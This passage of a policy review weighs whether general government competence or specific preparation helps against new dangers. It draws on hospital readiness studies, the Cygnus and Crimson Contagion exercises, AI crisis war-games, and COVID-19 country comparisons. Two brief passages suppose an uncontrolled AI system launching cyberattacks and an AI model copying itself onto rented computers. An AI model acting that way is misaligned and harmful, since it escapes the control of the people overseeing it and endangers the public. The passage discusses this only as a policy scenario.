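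The correlation between hospitals' scores was 0.55 for mass casualties and toxic releases, 0.54 for mass casualties and biological events, and 0.46 for toxic releases and biological events. (A correlation of 0 would mean that a hospital's rank on one type of emergency did not help predict its rank on the other, and 1 would mean that the rankings were identical.) These correlations are moderate, and they are imprecise because the sample had only 24 hospitals. On a rough calculation, a measured correlation of 0.5 in a sample that small is compatible with a true one between about 0.1 and 0.75.

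Training and drills were linked to readiness for the widest range of emergencies. Hospitals that scored well on training for one kind of emergency also tended to be readier for the other two, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.57. Equipment was mostly linked to readiness only for the emergency it was meant for. Having the gear for toxic releases, for example, went with readiness for toxic releases but not for the other two kinds. Some of the results are odd. For instance, good written procedures for mass casualties went with readiness for toxic releases but not for mass casualties.

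All these scores measure readiness as it appears in documents and inspections. The inspectors did not score how well staff performed in a drill, and the study contains no outcomes from real events. Adini and colleagues also don't make clear whether the 239 shared items counted towards all three scores. If they did, that overlap would produce some of the correlation. Israel's health ministry also already told every hospital to prepare for all three emergencies on similar principles, so a hospital that followed instructions would tend to score well on all three.

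The researchers concede that preparing for one emergency may not have helped hospitals prepare for the others. Strong leadership could have improved preparedness for all of them. That would weaken the case for all-hazards planning as a technique, but it would support the optimists' view that general competence helps. It would support that view only for hazards that the ministry had identified, described in guidelines and inspected hospitals for. The study left out radiological emergencies because only seven hospitals had a special procedure for them.

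### Routine emergencies and crises

Readiness of this kind may be of little use to people who do not recognise what they are facing. Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, who have taught crisis leadership at Harvard since 2002, distinguish routine emergencies from crises. Even a very large hurricane or forest fire is routine in their sense if responders have met the type before, have a plan for it and can adapt the plan to the details. In a routine emergency, experienced commanders give orders and others follow them. Howitt (2012), in *Catastrophic Disasters*, estimates that such events make up 98 per cent or more of what response organisations do.

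A crisis contains something significantly new. The event may be unprecedented, far bigger than anyone prepared for, or a combination of emergencies that nobody expected together, like the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident in Japan in 2011. Howitt stresses that novelty is relative to the people involved, so an event can be new to one city and familiar to another. In a crisis nobody is an expert on the whole problem, and the usual response may be useless or harmful. Responders have to work out what is happening, consult widely, improvise, and then return to a more normal chain of command to carry out their plan.

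These two ways of working can interfere with each other. Some crises first look like ordinary emergencies, and the first people sent to deal with them are chosen for their skill with ordinary ones. Howitt warns that these people may overlook signs that don't fit, keep using methods that have worked before, and hesitate to reverse course because it could hurt their careers. Lagadec, in *A New Cosmology of Risks and Crises*, quotes Admiral Thad Allen, who arrived in Louisiana about ten days after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, as saying that people there were still treating it as a common hurricane.

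General skill both helped and misled in the response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, when an oil rig exploded and millions of barrels leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. In an article for the Harvard Kennedy School, LoBianco relates Howitt's account of how Juliette Kayyem, working for Allen, coordinated about 50 federal agencies and officials from five states. The agencies included the State Department, in case oil reached Cuba, and the Food and Drug Administration, which decided when Gulf fishing could safely reopen. No oil-spill specialist would have known how to manage all of that.

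*The Deepwater Horizon Incident & Lessons Not Learned* (Bryant, 2011) describes agencies that expected to work under the National Response Framework, America's general guide to emergencies of all kinds, because they were used to it in a crisis. The framework wasn't designed for oil spills, which have a separate national plan. Responders using the framework and those using the oil spill plan took a long time to realise that they were following different plans, and some never reached a common understanding. The agencies were therefore misled by their habit of using an all-hazards plan.

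The Coast Guard had a better experience with another general tool, the Incident Command System, which gives every response the same basic structure of jobs and reporting lines. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Major Lessons Learned during Deepwater Horizon* concludes that the system's concepts and structure worked, though it identifies gaps in training, information management and control of the airspace. The agency was judging its own methods after using them for 15 years, so its conclusion deserves some discount. Still, a structure for dividing up work seems to carry over to new situations better than assumptions about which rules apply.

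Lagadec goes further than Howitt and thinks the whole approach of writing better plans is out of date. His most useful point is that crises can spread much faster than governments respond. In 2003 the respiratory disease SARS travelled from Hong Kong to Toronto within hours, and a power failure spread across the north-eastern United States in under a minute. He reckons governments need about ten days to get their systems running after a freak event. He also thinks that institutions promote people who run normal business well, and that auditors forgive failures more readily when the rules were followed. If so, an institution could become more competent by ordinary standards while getting worse in a crisis. But he argues from disasters that went badly, and these don't show how often ordinary competence was enough. Howitt notes that preparations made after SARS and bird flu greatly helped with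 the H1N1 influenza of 2009.

### Novel risks and generic capability

If plans can mislead, a generally competent institution needs something else to rely on. In a 2020 article, which NC State's *Imagining Unimaginable Risks* summarises, Leonard, Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes recommend that businesses have a "chief worry officer", someone with few daily duties who investigates anomalies that others would dismiss. At Nokia, staff had to report any unusual event in the supply chain to one senior executive. When a small and seemingly unimportant fire broke out at a supplier's semiconductor plant in March 2000, he investigated, realised that it could disrupt more than 5 per cent of Nokia's annual production, and quickly put together a team to deal with it.

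The habit of reporting anomalies is general competence, and any organisation could copy it. But the executive could see what the fire meant because he ran operations, logistics and sourcing, and knew how Nokia's phones were made. A health ministry that appointed a chief worry officer for AI would get the reports but might have no one who could interpret them, which is the sceptics' point about judgment.

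Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes also argue that people can sometimes foresee that surprises are coming without knowing what they will be. When Boeing built its 787 airliner, nearly all the suppliers, materials and processes were new. They think a senior risk manager should have expected trouble from that alone, before the seven major delays and the battery fires. Once trouble arrives, they advise companies to act early with a response that is good enough, watch what happens and revise it, but this is much less reassuring when a danger allows no second attempt.

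Borell draws on research on learning to argue that trainees need to see things vary if they are to handle situations they have never practised. Repeating one flood scenario teaches them that scenario. If the power fails in one exercise and the roads close in another, they start to notice that power and roads can vary, and can check both in the next emergency. Trainers can also replace a detail with the wider category it belongs to and then pick a different example from that category. For instance, they can treat a flooded bridge as a blocked supply route, and then use a strike at a port instead.

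On this account, general ability grows out of particular cases. Borell writes that "without a foundation in specifics the generic is pointless." His paper is theoretical, and he calls for more research but does not test whether such training works in unfamiliar emergencies. His account also implies that the training is limited, because people learn to notice the features that their trainers thought to vary, and a new danger may differ in some other way.

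### Exercise Cygnus

Exercises are the closest emergency researchers get to an experiment on a whole government. The UK held a large one, Exercise Cygnus, over three days in October 2016. According to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the official report, more than 950 people took part. They came from the Department of Health and 12 other government departments, the devolved administrations, the health service, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, the groups that coordinate emergency services and councils in each area. Most worked from their usual desks and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee.

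The designers set the exercise in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. In the scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. The evaluators concluded that Britain's command structures were a sound basis for responding, but that its plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. The weaknesses were therefore in the specific preparations for a pandemic rather than in the general system for managing emergencies.

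The evaluators found plans scattered across many documents with no overview, and some referred to organisations that no longer existed. Some local bodies were relying on what staff remembered from the 2009 pandemic, and those staff were leaving. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could take them. A few specialists, for example in managing large numbers of deaths, were indispensable, and groups without one sometimes skipped the subject. The evaluators also doubted that the same few experts could have supported every area of the country at once.

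Accounts differ on what happened next. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) records that the government accepted and acted on all 22 recommendations. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* reproduces an answer in which a minister credited Cygnus with draft legislation and stronger plans for expanding health services, and assured Parliament that the country "remains well prepared for infectious disease outbreaks". A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) does show some follow-up. It describes a further exercise, Pica, which in 2018 covered family doctors and other primary care that Cygnus had left out.

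The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* is much harsher. It finds that in many cases officials wrote lessons down and then forgot them or did nothing, and that producing reports had become an end in itself. The board responsible for pandemic readiness stopped meeting for a long time and did not resume until 23 January 2020. Officials had begun to study how East Asian countries quarantined people, but the department paused that work to free up staff time. The Inquiry's account is more persuasive than the department's, because a department can accept a recommendation and take it forward in a plan without ever finishing the work.

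Its other criticism is that planners lacked imagination. Before Covid-19, no exercise in any of the UK's four nations tested a pandemic-scale outbreak of a new infectious disease, so nobody practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. Cygnus did not deal with stopping the spread. A separate exercise, Alice, dealt with a highly dangerous infection, and its participants raised the importance of quarantine. Nobody at the health department or Public Health England considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might halt a new disease that could cause a pandemic. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not hear of Alice until 2022.

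Sceptics can point out that years of practice for influenza did not produce the testing system that a different virus required. Optimists can answer that much of what officials needed to know was already in government files, and that general competence means sharing reports, asking obvious questions and finishing agreed work. In the Inquiry's view, Britain would have been far better prepared if officials had acted on the lessons of past exercises.

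### Crimson Contagion

The United States ran a larger exercise, Crimson Contagion, in August 2019. According to HuffPost, the scenario involved a new influenza strain that began in China, travelled with tourists and became a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak, with 110 million Americans expected to fall ill. Participants came from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 87 hospitals, dozens of local health bodies and more than 100 private partners, according to the *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which was in charge of the response.

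HHS was in charge but had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments. It also lacked the more than $10 billion it would have needed immediately for vaccines and other supplies. The main federal disaster fund was probably unavailable, because the law did not define an influenza pandemic as a major disaster. HHS and FEMA tracked the situation on different computer systems and sent the White House separate briefings, which left people unsure which ones were official. States did not know how to ask for supplies or why the federal government refused some requests. The country also lacked the factories and raw materials to make enough masks, syringes or vaccines.

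Senior officials managed to hold their meetings remotely, and liaison staff between the health and emergency agencies proved valuable. But as with Cygnus, people who were willing and able to cooperate lacked powers, money and supplies that could only have come from earlier decisions.

HuffPost, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. It had little time to act. HHS's covering message to the findings is dated 9 December 2019, and the report came out in January 2020, as the real pandemic was beginning. Nobody could have built a mask industry by March, but officials could have settled who was in charge and how states should ask for help, since that needed agreement more than time.

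### Games about AI crises

Researchers have started to run similar exercises on AI, such as Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and technology companies while AI becomes steadily more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. Races between the teams tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. These findings are the impressions of the people who ran the games. They also depend on the rules, because the assumed speed of AI progress and likelihood of accidents determine much of how dangerous a race will be.

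RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called Infinite Potential, in which players act as the US president's senior national-security advisers. In one scenario they face cyberattacks and must work out whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or an AI system outside anyone's control is responsible. The answer matters because threatening retaliation might deter a government but not an uncontrolled AI system. Good chairing and clear minutes would help the players run the meeting, but not identify the attacker.

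These games test how people behave when they have to decide together under pressure, which Mengesha and colleagues' ratings of AI crises could not test. But the games have no equivalent of the 22 recommendations that followed Cygnus, to which a department at least had to respond, so their effect on policy is hard to trace.

### What exercises can and cannot reveal

Exercises are good at exposing missing roles, powers and information because players have to try to do things that planners took for granted. Anyone reading that HHS would lead the response might have assumed that it could instruct other departments. The gap in its authority became hard to ignore only when officials tried to lead. An AI exercise could expose similar gaps by having an official try to get a cloud company to shut down a customer's computers at two in the morning.

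Exercises are much worse at reproducing incentives. The players in Cygnus discussed mass burials and rationing hospital treatment without live news coverage or angry voters, and the evaluators admitted that no evidence supported the assumptions about how the public would react. Nobody playing an AI company risks the firm's money or their own job by slowing down. A team that behaves responsibly in a game may therefore race in reality if rivals would gain by moving first. Players may also take wilder risks in a game than they would in reality, because nothing is at stake.

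Because Cygnus started in the seventh week, the players already knew that they were in an influenza pandemic, so the exercise also could not test whether they would have noticed the outbreak or recognised what it was. These are the tasks that Howitt expects experienced responders to get wrong in a crisis. An exercise with a named disease and a start date removes most of that difficulty.

Learning from exercises is also slow. Public Health England's report on Cygnus is dated nine months after the exercise, and important work was unfinished three years later. The findings from Crimson Contagion took about four months to write up. That pace may be tolerable for influenza, but AI systems could change enough to make an exercise out of date before officials had acted on it.

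The Covid-19 Inquiry recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and wants outside experts from scientific, economic and social backgrounds to challenge the design and ask "what if" questions. By June 2025 the UK Government (2025) was publishing updates on its progress in holding regular exercises and releasing their findings. In 2016, an outside expert could easily have asked the designers of Cygnus to change one feature of the scenario, so that the players met a new virus in its first week and had a chance of containing it. The players would then have looked for a mass testing system and found that there wasn't one. A panel made up only of influenza specialists might not have thought of that change.

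## Country comparisons from the COVID-19 pandemic

Nearly every government faced COVID-19 within a few months. The pandemic caused about 22 million excess deaths, according to the estimate used by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Researchers had already scored most countries on how prepared they were for epidemics and how well their governments worked, so they could check afterwards whether higher scores went with fewer deaths. This is the largest test so far of whether competence helps against a new danger. It bears on the sceptics' claims about knowledge and speed and, less directly, on their claim about judgment.

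The pandemic was also an easier test than advanced AI would be. The virus was new, but the Inquiry lists ten major epidemics and pandemics between 1889 and 2016, and many governments had written plans for the next one. A government that reacted slowly in March 2020 had another chance to do better in the autumn. If general competence did little good in the pandemic, optimists should worry about how much it would help with AI, though even if competence did a lot of good, sceptics could still reply that AI will be harder.

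### Three possible sources of success

Researchers have looked at three things that might have helped a country, and it is important to keep them apart.

Pandemic preparedness is mostly specific capability. Its best-known measure is the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published in October 2019, weeks before the first known COVID-19 cases. According to Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining covid-19 performance*, experts answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, on topics such as laboratories, trained epidemiologists and emergency plans, and each country receives a score from 0 to 100 based on the answers.

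Government effectiveness is close to what this debate means by general competence. The World Bank's widely used measure of it is based on how good people think a country's public services and officials are in general.

The last is recent experience with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) or Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), two diseases caused by relatives of the COVID-19 virus. A country that had fought either one might have kept the laws, tools and habits it developed then.

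The index includes government effectiveness as an item in one of its six categories, the risk environment, which covers the political and social conditions that make a country vulnerable to outbreaks. A high-scoring country might therefore do well because of its general competence rather than its laboratories. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at the parts of the index separately.

### The highest-ranked countries did badly

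The United States ranked first on the index and the United Kingdom second. At an early press conference, England's deputy chief medical officer called the UK an "international exemplar" in preparedness, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*.

Both countries then did badly. Baum and colleagues report that by 19 October 2020, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.35. New Zealand, ranked 35th, and Vietnam, ranked 50th, had done far better than the two top-ranked countries. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* gives a similar correlation of 0.31 for deaths up to 1 July 2020, and 0.37 using the World Health Organization's (WHO) system for evaluating preparedness. Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2021) concluded in *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* that the index was a poor guide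 for managing an imminent crisis.

These early comparisons are weak evidence because they used officially reported deaths, did not adjust for age, and stopped within a year of the first cases. If taken at face value, the results would suggest that building specific capability was useless or harmful. They would also count somewhat against general competence, since the index includes some of it.

The relationship between countries' preparedness scores and their COVID-19 death rates depended heavily on when researchers stopped counting. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the two in the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation was 0.52, so better-prepared countries seemed to do worse. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction the index's designers would have expected.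 The virus may have reached some well-prepared countries first. Vaccines also arrived in the meantime, and some countries were better than others at administering them.

### How age can hide competence

COVID-19 killed old people at a much higher rate than young people, and countries with capable governments tend to have older populations. This age difference can distort comparisons of their death rates with those of other countries.

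Suppose the same share of people catch the virus in two countries, and it kills 5 per cent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of other infected people. In the older country, 20 per cent of people are over 65, so 1.08 per cent of the infected die. In the younger country, 4 per cent are over 65, so 0.30 per cent of the infected die. The older country's death rate is more than three times as high, even though its government performed no worse.

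Now suppose the older country's government is much more competent and prevents 40 per cent of the deaths. Its death rate falls to 0.65 per cent, which is still more than twice the younger country's.

| Invented example | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 4% |
| Expected deaths among the infected, given age | 1.08% | 0.30% |
| Actual deaths among the infected | 0.65% | 0.30% |
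| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Greater institutional competence is associated with a 40 per cent reduction in the ratio of a country's actual deaths to the number expected from its age structure. Without this adjustment for age, more competent countries had higher death rates, which would suggest that competence increases deaths.

Incomplete records distort the comparison in the same direction. Countries with good laboratories and prompt death certificates count most of their deaths, while others may miss nearly all of them. If the younger country in the example recorded only one death in three, its official rate would be 0.10 per cent, and the rate in the country with the competent government would look more than six times as high.

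*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects reported deaths for missing data, and then for age as well. Before any correction, each extra 10 per cent on the index was associated with about 3 per cent more deaths in the first 300 days after a country's first case. After correcting for missing data, it was associated with about 7 per cent fewer deaths, and after also correcting for age, about 10 per cent fewer. The corrections removed the apparent harm from preparedness, though only the last of the three results was clear enough to be worth much, and it was borderline.

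### The 2023 reanalysis

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, applied both corrections to 183 countries. They took estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that models disease worldwide. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The last row of the table above uses the same calculation. The ratio averaged 1.79 across the world's population and reached 14.3 in the worst-hit country.

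Index scores had a weak positive correlation with excess mortality (0.11) before the correction for age and a negative correlation (−0.39) after it. With national income held constant, the ratio was 0.21 lower for each extra five points on the index, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.37. A 20-point lead, about the gap between the average for rich countries and the world average, would correspond to a ratio about 0.84 lower, which is a large difference if preparedness caused it.

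The United States remained an exception. It had the highest score of all, but 40 of the 57 high-income countries had a lower ratio.

The parts of the index are more relevant to the question of general competence than the total. Government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio. Based on the squared correlations, it accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation between countries, compared with 15 per cent for the whole index. Several items that sound most relevant to a pandemic had much weaker correlations: −0.14 for laboratory systems, −0.11 for the number of epidemiologists, −0.12 for practising response plans and −0.03 for emergency operations.

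This is probably the best result for the optimists in the pandemic literature, but it has weaknesses. The link between the index and deaths disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced the IHME's estimates with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. All three sources use different methods to estimate deaths in countries with poor records. Ledesma and colleagues point out that the WHO and *The Economist* rely more on reported deaths, which could make their estimates worse. But the IHME also fills gaps with statistical models, and a model that assumes poorer and less well-run countries missed more deaths would help produce the result. Two members of the team, Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, also helped write the index, which is a reason to take the failed check seriously.

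The risk environment was the only category still associated with fewer deaths in all three sets of estimates. This suggests that general competence mattered more than specific capability, though the category also covers roads, inequality and other conditions that civil service reform would not quickly change.

### Islands

Geography can also hide the effect of preparedness. A 2024 analysis separated 49 islands from 145 other countries and territories. Among the non-islands, the correlation between index scores and age-adjusted excess mortality was −0.53, and each additional five points was associated with about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000 people after adjusting for income. Among the islands, the correlation was only −0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance.

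Islands averaged about 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 155 elsewhere, even though their average index score was slightly lower. Their death rate was probably lower because many of them closed their borders before the virus had spread. Being an island was not enough by itself, since the United Kingdom is an island and did not keep deaths low.

The index gave countries a higher mark if they had not recently restricted trade or travel because of disease. In the 2024 analysis, a higher mark on this item was associated with more deaths. Before the pandemic, many experts thought border closures did little good and a lot of economic damage, and the index reflected that view. The view seems to have been wrong for this virus, at least for places that could seal themselves off. Sceptics can fairly cite this as support for their claim about knowledge, because a well-run government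 that followed the best available advice would have kept its airports open. But it also shows that specific preparation can build a mistaken belief into the plan.

### Whether the index measures wealth

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared deaths in 59 countries in each year from 2020 to 2024 with the number predicted by the 2015 to 2019 trend. Across all 59, higher index scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The association mostly faded when they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately.

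Comparing all countries together can make preparedness appear to reduce deaths even when it makes no difference. Suppose that rich countries average about 58 on the index and have 10 per cent more deaths than normal, while poorer countries average about 47 and have 20 per cent more, and that scores are unrelated to deaths within each group. A line fitted to all the countries will still slope downwards, because the rich countries have both higher scores and lower excess mortality. The average scores are close to the real ones, but the death figures are invented.

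Jang and colleagues conclude that the index works better as a sign of a country's broader capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. That fits the optimists' view, since broader capacity includes competent government, but it also fits the view that wealth explains the differences in deaths. The two explanations are hard to separate, because competent government helps to make countries rich and rich countries can afford competent government. Splitting the sample also leaves fewer countries in each group, with a narrower range of scores, so a real but modest effect could easily go undetected.

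When Jang and colleagues considered all six categories together with economic development, two of them, the risk environment and early detection (laboratories and disease surveillance), were associated with lower mortality in 2021. Early detection is a specific capability, so this is some evidence that both general and specific abilities helped. However, the sample included only countries with complete monthly death records, and these were richer than average.

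### State capacity and trust

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), another large study that tested government effectiveness, came to a less encouraging conclusion. It covered 177 countries up to the end of September 2021 and looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of the infected died. It adjusted infections for factors such as altitude, season and income, and deaths among the infected for factors such as age, obesity, smoking and air pollution. It then tested 28 measures of preparedness, healthcare, government and society, one at a time.

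Countries that scored higher on the index, or on any of its categories, did not tend to have fewer infections or a lower death rate among the infected. The same was true of countries with more effective governments. Countries with more trust in government, more trust in other people, or less corruption tended to have fewer infections, but not a lower death rate among the infected. Age alone accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in that death rate.

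This study and the 2023 reanalysis disagree about government effectiveness, which is puzzling because both rely on estimates from the IHME. Some of the difference may come from analysing infections and the death rate among the infected separately. If a competent government reduced each by 10 per cent, total deaths would fall by 19 per cent, and a study of total deaths might detect that even if separate analyses missed both smaller effects. The adjustments may also contribute. A government that spent decades reducing smoking and air pollution deserves credit for the lives this saved in 2020, but Bollyky and colleagues removed those benefits before they tested government effectiveness. Nobody has shown that these possible explanations account for the whole disagreement.

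If the links between trust and infections are causal, the world would have had about 13 per cent fewer infections if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and about 40 per cent fewer if every country had at least as much trust between people. At least among countries rich enough to get vaccines easily, those with more trust and less corruption also vaccinated more people, which is one way that trust could have saved lives.

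But some of the surveys behind these figures took place as late as 2021, so people may have trusted their government more because it had handled the pandemic well. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids this problem by using survey answers from 2002 to 2018. It also finds that higher trust went with lower mortality, so the link probably doesn't exist only because good performance raised trust.

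Trust makes the last of the four tasks, carrying out a decision, much easier. It is distinct from competence, since a government can be skilled and widely disliked, and trust between neighbours may owe little to the government. *Why political trust and voluntary compliance have been key to government pandemic responsiveness in Europe* (Besley and Dann, 2023) treats people's willingness to comply as one of the foundations of state capacity. Police cannot monitor every home, so a rule against visiting friends works only if most people choose to follow it. Trust would matter less for a danger that officials and a few companies could contain by themselves, as they might with an AI model that had copied itself onto rented computers.

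### Whether effective governments acted later

The evidence on speed is less favorable to the view that general institutional competence helps. Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, studied when up to 31 European countries closed their schools and imposed national lockdowns before April 2020. They measured delay mainly by the number of confirmed cases a country had when it announced each step.

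More effective governments acted later. A rise of one standard deviation in government effectiveness, a typical gap between countries, was associated with nearly three times as many cases when schools closed. When the researchers allowed for income, hospital beds and the date of a country's first case, the same gap was associated with about twice as many cases. Countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index were also slower to respond, as were those whose governments regularly took expert advice early in making policy. Countries with a recently updated pandemic plan did not respond faster.

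If infections double every three days, a government that waits six more days will face four times as many.

Toshkov and colleagues suggest that high capacity may have given governments false confidence that they could deal with the consequences later. Governments in poorer countries with weaker hospitals knew that they could not, so they acted quickly and heavy-handedly. Some of them, mainly in Eastern Europe, then grew overconfident after escaping the first wave and reacted too slowly to the second. If this is right, the optimists' theory overlooks a drawback of competence, which is that people who are used to coping take longer to become alarmed.

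There are other explanations. Effective governments probably tested more people, so they would have had more confirmed cases at the same stage of the outbreak and would look slower than they were. Toshkov and colleagues got similar results when they counted days since the first confirmed case, but a government that is good at finding cases also finds its first one earlier. Countries with high trust also acted later, which may have been reasonable because people there might keep their distance without an order. Sweden's government gave this reason for keeping schools open. The researchers present their results as promising hypotheses, and a sample of at most 31 countries can't support a stronger conclusion.

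Two of their results fit the sceptics' claims about knowledge and judgment. Governments with a separate health ministry acted sooner, and governments whose health minister had medical training closed schools sooner. When both factors were included in the same calculation, having a medically trained minister was associated with about a quarter as many cases at the time of closure. An official with specialist training may have understood the reports from Italian hospitals sooner. But Eastern European countries were also more likely to have a separate health ministry, so this may partly be a difference between regions.

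### Britain's plan for influenza

The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in July 2024, found that the United Kingdom, despite its high score, had "prepared for the wrong pandemic." The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Officials virtually abandoned it when COVID-19 arrived. The strategy put too little emphasis on preventing an outbreak from spreading and on how the response itself would affect the economy and society.

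The Inquiry criticises officials for preparing for influenza and effectively nothing else, not for putting influenza first. Influenza was, and still is, the biggest single predictable threat of this kind, but coronaviruses had caused three of the four large outbreaks of dangerous new disease since 2000. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness, said a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

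So the relevant knowledge existed, and the sceptics' claim about knowledge is weaker in this case. The failure was closer to one of judgment. Ministers, who often had no training in emergencies, heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough, and their advisers suffered from groupthink. The Inquiry also says the planning system had become labyrinthine. Better general habits would have helped with all of this. Exercise Cygnus had shown in 2016 that Britain could run an emergency meeting well but still lack what the meeting would need.

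Optimists may plausibly conclude that Britain was never as competent as its scores implied. But if experts can recognise a competent government only after it has succeeded, a funder cannot tell which reforms make governments competent.

The Inquiry also had the benefit of hindsight and studied only one country, so it can't show that a broader plan would have saved lives elsewhere. Whitworth and his fellow expert Charlotte Hammer told it that nobody could reasonably expect the country to have been fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen. The Inquiry agreed, and warned that false alarms also do harm, because people stop listening after too many of them. Some of the changes it proposed are general, such as having governments consider a wider range of scenarios instead of planning around a single reasonable worst case, and using outside "red teams" to challenge official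 advice.

### Experience of SARS and MERS

A popular explanation for East Asia's early success is that its governments had learned from SARS and MERS. In 2002 and 2003, SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 of them, mostly in East Asia. Only four cases were in the United Kingdom. In 2015, a single traveller returning from the Middle East set off an outbreak of MERS in South Korean hospitals and clinics.

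South Korea changed its laws after its MERS outbreak. Regulators gained the power to approve new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency, and health officials gained access to phone and bank card records to trace infected people's movements. The country used both powers within weeks of its first COVID-19 cases. These are specific capabilities, so South Korea's success in 2020 is weak evidence that general competence helps. Still, the ability to learn from a failure is part of general competence, and British officials could also have learned from reports on SARS and MERS.

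It is much harder to show that experience explains the differences between countries. Only a handful of places had serious outbreaks of SARS or MERS, and they had other advantages. Singapore had a SARS outbreak, but it is also an island with one of the world's most effective governments. Taiwan is an island too. South Korea is nearly one in practice, because its only land border is closed, and it ranked in the top ten on the Global Health Security Index. Any of these advantages could account for their results.

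Cases that separate the explanations give conflicting evidence. Vietnam had a SARS outbreak in 2003 and kept COVID-19 infections very low in 2020, even though it was much poorer than the others and had only a middling index score. This suggests that experience helped. Canada had a serious SARS outbreak in Toronto in 2003 but did not contain COVID-19 nearly as well. New Zealand and Iceland did very well with almost no experience of either disease.

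Bollyky and colleagues included a measure of earlier exposure to related coronaviruses, and it had no clear effect. But they were interested in whether people might already have some immunity, so they measured exposure by the number of local bat species that can carry such viruses, which did not capture what health ministries had learned.

### A defence of the index

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that critics expect too much of preparedness scores. The scores are meant to help governments and donors find gaps, such as the lack of a laboratory that can identify a dangerous virus. A list of capacities cannot predict whether leaders will use them. Governments can press one another to build laboratories, but they can't hold one another to account for electing sensible leaders or being trusted.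 On this view, the capacities are necessary for a good response but not sufficient.

The American response fits this argument because it had problems that more training would not have solved. The United States scored high for training epidemiologists, but Baum and colleagues describe how political interference kept its main public health agency from applying what they knew. Ledesma and colleagues add that states acted independently and that early rules delayed the use of new tests.

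The defence is fair to people who use the index as a checklist, but it is a less convincing answer to the evidence. If bad leadership can explain every well-prepared country that failed, no result could count against the index. The claim that the capacities are necessary also needs support. Bollyky and colleagues name Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic as countries that scored low but still had low infection and death rates after adjustment. Records in very poor countries are unreliable, so Burundi's true rates may have been higher. Even so, a donor with a limited budget needs to know which gaps lead to deaths, and a checklist cannot show this if it treats an unused operations centre and a missing laboratory alike.

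Stoto and colleagues also welcome the 2023 reanalysis as a sign that the index captures resilience as well as preparedness. They say the risk environment had the strongest link to mortality with the other parts of the index held constant, but Ledesma and colleagues tested each part separately and held only income constant. Countries that do well on one part tend to do well on the others, so the analysis cannot show how much each part contributed by itself.

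The advice to study how responses worked in detail, instead of relying on a single score, is sound. A country that noticed the virus early but could not decide what to do may have the same death rate as one that noticed late but decided well, so a reformer cannot tell from the death rate which problem to fix.

### Limits of correlation across countries

Researchers comparing countries can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Comparing parts of one country removes some of the unmeasured differences, since American states share a currency, a federal government and a supply of vaccines. The results are also mixed. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, compared the 50 states and the District of Columbia on two preparedness indices during 2020. In the first of three periods, states rated as better prepared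 on either index had higher reported death rates. In the second, a better rating on one index was associated with lower excess mortality. He found no other clear links.

Reasonable choices by researchers about dates, the source of death estimates and the treatment of islands have also reversed results, so any single correlation deserves less weight, whichever side it supports. Government effectiveness has the better record of the two main predictors, but that record depends heavily on one study that another large study contradicts.

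Even a reliable link between government effectiveness and pandemic outcomes would not show a funder what a reform would achieve. Denmark's levels of trust and effectiveness took generations to develop. A programme that trains a thousand officials in another country may raise that country's effectiveness score without giving it what made Denmark do well. To measure the effect of reform, researchers would need to compare governments that had improved shortly before the pandemic, for reasons unrelated to health, with similar governments that had not.

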